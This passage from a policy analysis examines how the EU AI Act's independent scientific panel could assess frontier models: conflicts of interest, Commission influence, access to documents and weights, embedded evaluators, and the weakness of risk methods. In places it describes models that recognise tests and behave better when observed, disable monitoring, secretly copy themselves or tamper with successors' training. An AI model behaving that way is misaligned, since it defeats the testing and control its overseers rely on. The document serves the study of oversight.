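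The case law is less useful when the concern is that panel members are too close to a provider. If such members helped to defeat an alert, the provider would have no restriction to challenge, and an outsider would find it hard to bring a case. A consumer group could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot make binding decisions.

### How the medicines agency's rules compare

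EMA's policy distinguishes direct interests, such as consultancy for a company, from indirect ones, such as leading a company-sponsored trial. A published table lists what experts with each kind of interest may do. The left-hand column below follows the Court of Justice of the European Union's account of the law and the 2016 version of the policy, which applied in the Hopveus case.

| | Medicines agency | Scientific panel |
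|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect impartiality | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence |
| When experts declare interests | Every year, and at each meeting for items on the agenda | Before appointment and whenever circumstances change |
| Shares | The ban on financial interests covers them | Members declare larger holdings, but no express ban applies |
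| General consultancy for companies | No place in an expert group | No place on the panel if the contract could affect independence |
| Leading a company-sponsored study | The expert may discuss the product but not vote on it | If only the employer has a contract, the Commission decides case by case |

The biggest difference is that EMA's experts know in advance which restrictions most ties will bring. The panel's secretariat has more freedom to fit a restriction to the case, but it is more exposed to complaints that it treated two members differently. EMA's detailed rules still did not protect it in 2024. Its policy on ties to rival products mainly restricted chairs, rapporteurs and others in leading roles, and only where there were one or two rivals. The outcome suggests that an expert can have a conflict of interest even when the written policy lets them take part.

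The panel could easily adopt the practice of having members declare their interests at each meeting. Members made their existing declarations before anyone knew which models they would examine, and a tie that looked harmless in 2025 might matter a great deal once an alert concerns a particular company.

### Would stricter rules exclude the people who know the models?

The usual objection to strict independence rules is that they leave a committee with too little expertise. Commenting on *D & A Pharma*, LexisNexis expected difficulties for EMA and similar bodies, particularly with rare diseases, where there are few well-qualified experts and most of them work with the industry. Frontier AI presents a somewhat similar problem. A few companies build the most capable models, and people who have worked for those companies or tested models with their permission hold much of the practical knowledge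 of how these models fail.

ICCL rejected this argument before the Commission had published its draft. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (ICCL, 2024) argued that companies had spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators, so the Commission had to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. ICCL warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not impartial, and cited *D & A Pharma*. It did not expect a shortage of candidates, because the Commission and the member states fund many of the best academics. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

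ICCL's letter is convincing about the legal risk but less so about the supply of experts. It quotes an American competition official who thinks truly neutral academic experts are becoming rare. If companies have as much influence over academia as the letter suggests, 60 excellent researchers without any ties to them will be hard to find.

As a compromise, members with ties to a company could share what they know without voting. EMA's policy already lets someone who has led a company's trial discuss the drug but not vote on it. The panel could let a company's former engineer speak at a hearing, publish who took part, and leave the drafting and the vote to others. That would keep most of the expertise. But each member excluded from the vote makes it harder to reach 31 votes, so this works best if few members have such ties.

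The AI Office has been considering a broader independence test for the outside evaluators whom providers use to assess their own models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The Office's current view, which may change, is that evaluators should be free from a provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence" and be scored on their independence and qualifications. Financial influence would cover shares and large grants, which Article 10 does not mention. It would be odd if the regulator's advisers faced a looser test than evaluators who assess a model for its developer.

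### How much influence does the Commission have?

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission or its AI Office can influence the panel in at least five ways:

- The Commission selects the members and decides whether to renew their terms. It also picks their replacements, normally from its own reserve list.
- It appoints the chair and vice-chair, though the panel recommends them.
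- It chooses who works on each task, after consulting the chair.
- Its staff run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the rules of procedure.
- The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality.

Under the call for experts, a member can also be dismissed if they are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". This is vague enough to worry an outspoken member. The regulation's grounds for dismissal are narrower and do not include this one, and a dismissed member could argue that the call cannot add to them.

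The prospect of renewal may influence members more subtly than the threat of dismissal. The first members' terms end in 2028, and the regulation sets no criteria for who may stay. A member who hopes for a second term might hesitate to embarrass the Commission with an alert. This risk comes from the panel's design and does not imply that any member has behaved this way.

The members' independence has some protection. The Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone, and almost all the panel's work is part-time, so they do not depend on the Commission for a living. Most importantly, they can start alerts themselves. Article 7(2) extends this power to "other tasks of the scientific panel", so they could also prepare an opinion without being asked. For example, if the Commission planned to restrict a model without consulting the panel, the members could examine the evidence available to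 them and give their view.

The panel's members still depend on the Commission for much of what they need to write a good opinion, including staff support and any documents that a provider has not published. At the panel's November meeting, the AI Office presented its own priorities for scientific input and invited members to suggest topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission. This is a normal way to plan advisory work, but if the Office's requests fill the members' limited time, they may rarely be able to use their right to choose their own subjects.

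None of this is likely to disqualify the panel in court. The Commission also appointed the members of SCAN, but the court in *Pfizer* treated them as independent experts. SCAN even disagreed with the ban the Commission went on to support. The case for loosening the Commission's control is therefore mainly practical. An opinion that supports a restriction will persuade judges and the public more easily if the Commission could not have arranged the result. Fixed, non-renewable terms and a secretariat outside the AI Office would both help. With non-renewable terms, the panel would lose experience every two years, though longer terms could make up for that.

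### What becomes public

Article 12 of the European Commission's implementing regulation makes transparency a principle of the panel's work. The secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, and the participants and conclusions of hearings. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

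The exception for business information also appears in the rules on medicines and chemicals. An opinion on a frontier model might have to describe the model's architecture or an unpatched weakness, and the public version could leave out those passages. The exception for "strategic interests" is less familiar, and the regulation does not define the term. It could reasonably cover a method for attacking power stations, but an official might also use it to withhold an opinion that was awkward for a European AI company, by arguing that the EU has a strategic interest in the company's success.

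Under the European Commission's call, by contrast, the secretariat may withhold a document only if disclosing it would undermine an interest protected by the EU's general law on access to documents. The law's list of protected interests includes public security and commercial interests, and in many cases an overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh them. The regulation takes precedence over the call, but reading "strategic interests" in line with that list would keep the exception within reasonable limits.

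### Will anyone see the alerts?

Article 12 does not mention qualified alerts. The stronger argument is that alerts are not opinions, because the Commission treats them as different documents. Its call for experts refers to "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" when it describes who prepares them, but only to opinions and recommendations when it lists what the secretariat will publish. The argument for counting an alert as a kind of opinion is that alerting the AI Office is among the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) and an alert must contain reasons.

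The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) asked the Commission to publish alerts without details that would identify the model or the provider, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each one. The final regulation requires neither, so the secretariat probably has no duty to publish an alert, although Article 12 does not forbid it.

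Members have signed a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission could dismiss them for publishing an alert that contained confidential information. A journalist could request the alert under the law on access to documents, but the Commission could refuse if disclosure would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there was an overriding public interest in publication. A request would be more likely to succeed after the investigation had ended.

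Removing the company's name from an alert would not always protect the company. If an alert described a model released in March that had broken into hospital systems, people in the industry could probably guess which one it was. Publishing an alert at once could therefore damage a company over a suspicion that the AI Office later found to be unfounded. But if the alert stayed secret permanently, hospitals using the model would not learn of the risk from it, and outside researchers could not check the panel's reasoning. A better rule would be to publish a redacted alert once the Office had decided what to do, with an earlier warning if people needed to protect themselves.

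Publication would also help the Commission in court. In *Alpharma*, the judges refused to treat the Standing Committee's discussions as scientific advice, partly because outsiders could not read them. A provider facing a restriction would normally see the evidence against it in the Commission's file, but that would not provide the public transparency the court had in mind. The Commission could meet that requirement more easily with a published panel opinion than with an unpublished alert.

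The AI Office's own decisions are even less visible. In its submission on the draft, ICCL asked that the Office be given a deadline to process the panel's requests and be required to publish its reasons for granting or refusing them. The final text sets a two-week deadline but does not require publication. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for information, so national governments will know about refusals that may never become public.

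The public record of members' interests is also incomplete. Under the European Commission's call, a member's declaration stays online only while they are on the panel, and the Commission asks search engines not to list it. Article 12 does not require the secretariat to publish what it decided about a declared interest, whom it excluded from a vote, or how each member voted. A reader may therefore learn that a member once advised an AI company but be unable to find out whether that member helped decide on an alert about one of the company's competitors.

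## What can the panel see of a model?

A panel member can open an account with a chatbot and test it like any other customer. Information the provider does not publish, such as the results of its internal safety tests, is much harder to see because the panel cannot order a provider to disclose anything. According to Recital 163, the panel can ask the Commission to require documents or information from the provider.

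### Asking for a provider's documents

Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, read with Article 7 on appointments, amount to six steps:

1. The Commission, after consulting the panel's chair, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors for a task.
2. At least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
3. The rapporteur sends the request to the AI Office. It must show that a refusal "will prevent" the rapporteur from carrying out the task, and that it asks for no more material or detail than the task needs.
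4. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks for more information, the two weeks run from when the request is complete.
5. If the Office is satisfied, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends the provider a request for information under Article 91.
6. Once the provider has answered, the rapporteur promises to use the material only for the stated purpose and describes how they will keep it safe. The Office then gives the three members access for a limited time, which it can extend.

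The AI Office can therefore refuse at two points. In step 4 it can find the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and must then give reasons. In step 6 it can withhold material the provider has already handed over if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality, and the regulation does not expressly require it to give reasons. For example, the Office might accept that a professor needs the documents but withhold them because she plans to read them on an ordinary university laptop.

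The test in step 3 is awkward when the task is an alert, which needs only a "reason to suspect" a risk. If the members have such a reason, the Office can reply that they can issue the alert without the documents. If they don't, the request may look like a search for one. The rapporteur's best answer is probably that an alert must also be "duly reasoned", and that a specific document would settle a specific doubt.

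The procedure is also slow. Suppose the members who drafted the fictional Tern-3 alert had wanted to see Norrby's own security tests. They start the procedure on 11 January 2027, the Commission appoints a rapporteur on 25 January, and 20 members authorise the request by 8 February. The AI Office takes the full two weeks it is allowed, and the Commission then gives Norrby four weeks to answer. The documents arrive on 22 March, two weeks after the panel voted in the original example.

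Even a successful request gets the rapporteur only the "documentation or information" that the provider sends in reply, not a special account for testing the model. The implementing regulation does not entitle the panel to anything the AI Office has learned from its compliance dialogues with providers.

### Voting on evidence that three members have read

In a full panel, an alert needs 31 votes, but only three members may read documents obtained through this procedure, so at least 28 votes must come from members who have not read them.

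The wording of the European Commission's regulation mostly supports this reading. Article 16 refers to granting "the scientific panel access", which could mean every panel member. But Article 17, the more specific rule, restricts access to "the appointed rapporteur and contributors", and the recitals do the same.

It is less clear what the three may tell their colleagues. Members must not "divulge" confidential information, and the regulation does not specify whether this covers conversations with other members, who have signed the same confidentiality declaration. The rapporteur may use the documents for the stated purpose. If that purpose is to prepare an alert, the rapporteur should be able to include the relevant facts in the draft, since members can hardly adopt a reasoned alert without reading the reasons. The other 57 members could therefore probably read a summary but not check it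 against the documents.

Committees often rely on a rapporteur's summary, and a court would not necessarily object. But the summary may leave out a detail that would have changed the vote, such as that a model broke into a hospital system only after an engineer had given it a password. In the titanium dioxide case, the expert committee misinterpreted a single study. Colleagues can catch such a mistake more easily if they can read the study themselves.

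The Commission gives wider access to documents when a company faces a fine. Under its 2026 rules on evaluations and fines, a limited number of the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents on the file, on strict terms. The Commission can also require the owner of a secret to supply a short, non-confidential description of each passage removed. Letting more panel members read a provider's documents would probably require an amendment to the 2025 regulation, but the panel's rules of procedure could provide for the rapporteur to write similar descriptions for the other members.

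This difficulty affects only alerts that depend on confidential documents. When an alert is based on public tests, every member can examine the evidence and other researchers can repeat the tests.

### When members start an alert themselves

Only a rapporteur can request documents, so members who begin an alert on their own initiative may be unable to make a request. The Commission could solve this by appointing a rapporteur, which Article 7(2) allows for any of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), including alerting the AI Office.

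However, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for an alert that members are still preparing, but it does not have to. The European Commission's regulation makes the appointment compulsory in other cases. The Commission "shall" appoint a rapporteur when the AI Office accepts a national authority's request for help, and the secretariat "shall" appoint one when the Office decides to act on an alert.

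The Commission also chooses who gets the post, on grounds that include expertise, availability and security concerns. If it picks someone other than the members who had the suspicion, those members would have to leave part of their investigation to a colleague and could not read the documents themselves.

Members can avoid the problem by issuing the alert first, on public evidence, and leaving the AI Office to seek the documents. If the Office acts on the alert, the panel gets a rapporteur, who could then request more. This works for a danger that outsiders can demonstrate, like the Tern-3 break-ins, but works badly if the company holds the main evidence, because members may lack the facts for a reasoned alert. The simplest remedy would be for the Commission to commit to appointing a rapporteur whenever 20 members ask for one, since the document request needs their support anyway.

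### Access to the model itself

The AI Office can see far more of a model than the panel can if it evaluates the model under Article 92. That article lets the Commission request access through APIs (interfaces that let a tester's software send questions to the model) or other technical means, including source code. The provider faces a fine if it refuses.

Under the 2026 rules, the European Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the means to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is in use. It can set a minimum speed and capacity for this access, so that a provider cannot grant it but answer only a few questions an hour. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, because a provider could otherwise study the questions and train the model to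 pass.

The Office does not have to pass any of this on to the panel, and outside experts who evaluate a model must keep sensitive information confidential. A panel member is therefore most likely to work directly with a model's internals if the Commission appoints them as an evaluator.

Even when the European Commission directly appoints panel members as evaluators, its rules require it to vet them. It must consider an evaluator's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and any shared ownership, management or staff. It must also check whether the evaluator has proper information security or can use someone else's. The provider of the model being evaluated may object to the choice.

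A panel member who evaluates a model may have to give up a panel task such as advising on measures after an alert, because they would be judging the importance of their own test results. But the rule covers only a "currently assigned task". A member drafting an alert on their own initiative has no assigned task, and voting is probably not one either. As worded, the rule would let someone help write an alert about Tern-3, test the model for the Commission and later vote on the panel's opinion. Norrby would surely complain, so the panel would be wise to address this overlap in its rules of procedure.

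METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists technical assistance to the AI Office among its partnerships. It also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Commission would have to consider those ties before appointing it to test either company's models.

### What each kind of access can show

Tests through a public account can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly rule one out. Tern-3 showed that it could break into the test system by succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts. If all 20 had failed, the model might still have succeeded with better instructions or tools, or its safeguards might have blocked requests that a determined attacker would have known how to disguise.

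Rare behaviour is even harder to find. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one of every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). The tester would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A company whose model performs millions of tasks a week may already have hundreds of examples in its records.

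The provider's documents can show what it tested, what it found and what it decided to do. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A panel rapporteur could ask for similar material. It may reveal a gap between a company's public claims and its private doubts, but the company wrote it, and a reader cannot learn from it what the company never tested.

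With direct access to the model's weights, a tester can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what it can do without its safeguards. A tester can also look for signs that the model detects when it is being tested, since it may then behave better than usual. The raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, can help distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

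Training records can show when a behaviour first appeared and whether training rewarded it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, an evaluator needs to know whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings.

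| Access | What it can show | How a panel member could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | That a model can do something harmful | An ordinary account |
| The provider's documents | What the provider tested, found and decided | A request to the AI Office, as rapporteur or contributor |
| Weights and raw chains of thought | Abilities behind the safeguards, and signs that the model recognises tests | Appointment as an evaluator |
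| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it | A document request, or perhaps appointment as an evaluator |
| Staff and working practices | Whether monitoring covers every use, and how the company reacts to warnings | No clear route of the panel's own |

The fourth row is marked "perhaps" because Article 92 concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a provider might argue that records of its training are documents, which the Commission has to request separately. For the last row, the AI Office can ask about internal procedures in a structured dialogue before an evaluation, but the rules do not mention interviews with staff.

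### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two American companies voluntarily gave outside evaluators some of the access in the lower rows of that table. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like" access. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

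OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table draws on the companies' and evaluators' announcements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of them at length.

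| Arrangement | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of the company's models and research | Comparable to an employee's, for six people |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for six people over four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding successful attempts) | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records |
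| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Anthropic's arrangement looks broader, because OpenAI's evaluators each have a defined subject and selected material. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and has to approve the staff Transluce sends. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees that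 the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

The evaluators also face limits on what they may publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

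OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that, in return, Apollo may explain publicly how its access was limited. Transluce has a similar right, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

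These reports are useful to the panel but incomplete. Members could cite METR's conclusions in an alert, but neither they nor a judge could check the redacted evidence behind them. A rapporteur could ask the AI Office to obtain the unredacted version from the company. The request would be easy to define and would cover one existing document, which should help show that it is proportionate. The company would probably object that it had shared its secrets with the evaluator in confidence. This confidentiality is a reason to protect the document carefully, but the Act does not exempt it from a request.

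The Commission should not assume that voluntary access will continue. A provider can legally end a voluntary pilot, whereas it can be fined for refusing the Commission access under Article 92. A comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed out that METR had admitted companies could leave that exercise silently at any time. The report itself called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to an assessor and to the public.

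### Mythos and models kept off the market

Earlier in 2026, the EU had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill when it wanted access to the company's new model, Mythos, which could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic's "The Briefing"* reports that Anthropic held back the release and committed $100 million in usage credits to organisations defending against attacks. British, American and Canadian authorities held emergency briefings on what to do.

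Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Pisonero Hernández reports the answer from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. It could also draw on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She added that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026.

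That answer is right for models on the EU market, but a model like Mythos is a harder case because the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. A provider that keeps a powerful model for its own staff, or shares it with a few partners outside Europe, could argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate it. That argument would be weaker if the provider supplied the model to even a few European customers. The same limit applies to the panel, since its alerts concern general-purpose models as the Act defines them.

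Some of the worst dangers may arise before a model is released. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that secretly runs copies of itself inside its developer, or tampers with the training of its successor. Such a model could affect people in Europe without ever being on sale there. After the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, the Commission could at least question the companies responsible, but the panel had no power of its own to inspect the models involved.

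Some proposals go further than the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the amount of computation used and the results of safety tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The Commission can already demand the same access as an employee for a particular evaluation, but its decision must set conditions and a time limit, so a permanent team would probably need a new legal basis or the company's consent.

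Martino Lena argues that access would still not be enough, because safety also depends on how companies decide what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public classification of these decisions that would make them visible without dictating them. The classification would also help a panel rapporteur, who can request a record of why testing stopped only if the company made one.

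## Are expertise and science advanced enough to judge these risks?

Even with full access to a model, the panel would need members who could interpret what they found and methods for judging risk from test results. The methods are the bigger worry. Researchers can often show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but even the best of them can rarely say how likely it is to cause harm.

### Who the Commission was looking for

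The European Commission's call for experts listed eight fields, and candidates had to know at least one of them:

- testing what models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks;
- misuse and other systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, discrimination and loss of control;
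- attacks on computer systems with a model's help;
- providers' own security against the theft or leak of a model;
- risks that emerge from a model's tendencies and abilities, such as deception or self-replication;
- measuring the computation used in training.

Candidates also needed "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of AI's effects, which favours people who already work on AI. A virologist who knew how hard it is to grow a dangerous virus but had published nothing about AI would have struggled to meet this condition.

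If each member covered one field and the Commission had spread them evenly, there would be seven or eight people per field. Many members surely cover several fields, but most of the 31 votes for an alert about biological weapons would probably still come from people who specialise in something else. The alert could be good anyway if the people who drafted it knew the subject. The panel can also ask the secretariat for additional expertise, so it could consult a virologist.

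### Quotas and part-time service

As well as capping each EU or EEA country at three members, the call set a minimum of one. Both limits apply only if suitable candidates exist and the panel still covers the fields it needs. The European Commission's list of members breaks down like this:

| Nationality | Countries | Members |
|---|---|---|
| EU, three members each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
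| EU, two members each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| EU, one member each | The other 14 countries | 14 |
| EEA outside the EU | Iceland, Norway | 2 |
| Elsewhere | Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

The limits may have kept some good people off the panel. Seven countries reached the maximum, so the Commission would have had to reject a fourth German or Swede, however able, unless that person filled a gap in expertise. The four-fifths rule left room for only one more expert from outside the EU and EEA, although many of the people who study frontier models work in the United States.

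However, the quotas are based on experts' nationality, regardless of where they work. José Hernández-Orallo counts as Spanish but works in Cambridge, and Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but works for the American Center for AI Safety. Sahar Abdelnabi, an Egyptian, and Maksym Andriushchenko, a Ukrainian, both work in Germany but fill places for third-country nationals. A provider would therefore be unlikely to win a case by pointing to the quotas. It would have to show that the experts behind an opinion did not know the subject.

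Part-time service is a more serious limit, although it lets members keep their research jobs and so stay up to date in a field that changes every few months. The call asks them to attend meetings regularly and comment on documents, which a busy professor can manage, but testing a frontier model takes much more time. If Apollo Research's six evaluators at OpenAI work full time for their four months, they will do 24 months of work. Ten panel members working one day a week would take a year to do the same amount.

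The AI Office or its contractors will therefore have to do most of the heavy testing. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Office's AI safety unit had about 40 people in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise suits a case like the fictional Tern-3 break-ins better than one about pathogens or the manipulation of voters. The unit is also small for its task. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and matching that team at seven companies would take 42 people.

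### What a toxicologist has and an AI evaluator lacks

A committee assessing a new sweetener can follow a settled routine. Suppose toxicologists feed it to rats at several doses and find that the highest dose that does no harm is 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divide this by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, which gives a safe daily intake of 5 milligrams per kilogram. Dietary surveys then show that the heaviest consumers take in 2 milligrams per kilogram. The routine doesn't produce a probability of illness, but it does produce a safety margin, and everyone can see how large the margin is and argue about each number.

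AI evaluators have a partial substitute for each step.

| Step | Sweetener | AI model | What is missing for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hazard | Animal tests | Capability tests, attempts to provoke misbehaviour, incident reports | A way to find dangers that nobody thought to test |
| Describing it | A curve relating dose to harm | Trials comparing people with and without the model | A unit of dose, and a link between test scores and harm |
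| Estimating exposure | Dietary surveys | Usage records, and checks on how much use the safeguards cover | The number of people who would try to cause harm |
| Judging the risk | Comparing intake with the safe dose | A rating such as "low" | A probability with a stated range |

Training computation may look like a dose, but nobody has a curve that relates it to the number of people harmed.

Exposure is hard to estimate from outside a company because it depends on details that capability tests don't reveal. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Someone testing the public version during those months would have encountered the filters and learned nothing about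 the gap.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience for the eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no teaching in the biology, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

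The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. That difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

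This trial is close to what a risk assessor needs, because it measures an effect on people and gives limits for it. But so few participants finished the core tasks that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the steps into one project, so the result does not show how likely it is that a beginner could make a virus at home. They found no simple dose-response relationship, as people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

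The forecasts give reason for caution about any expert panel. In a companion survey, specialists and forecasters with good track records expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Their forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. There is no obvious reason to think that 60 AI experts, voting on a similar question without a trial to guide them, would have come closer.

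### Models that recognise a test

Researchers in 2026 found that some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a sweetener affects a rat in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested could weaken the results of tests for misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

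Running more tests does not solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2 percent of their tests. Running 100,000 tests will make that figure precise, but it will still be a tenth of the real rate. The error also favours the provider, so a court could not assume that mistakes would cancel out.

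Testers can make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, but they would then have to show that the correction worked.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the reasons

Companies' own risk assessments fill part of the gap, but they mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 186-page report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It describes severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

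The combined strength of four such claims depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at one to one and each line of evidence divides them by three. If the four lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 percent. If all four rest on the same tests, they count as one line of evidence, and the probability is 25 percent. Ratings in words make it hard for a reader to tell which calculation the company has in mind.

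The overall rating has the same weakness. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. These labels don't show whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold, which an official would want to know when deciding whether it was acceptable.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.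 Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do much damage, the case for its safety soon weakens as newer models become more capable.

METR reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low, but found the evidence for that conclusion inadequate. In November, METR had much greater access and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the mid-July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

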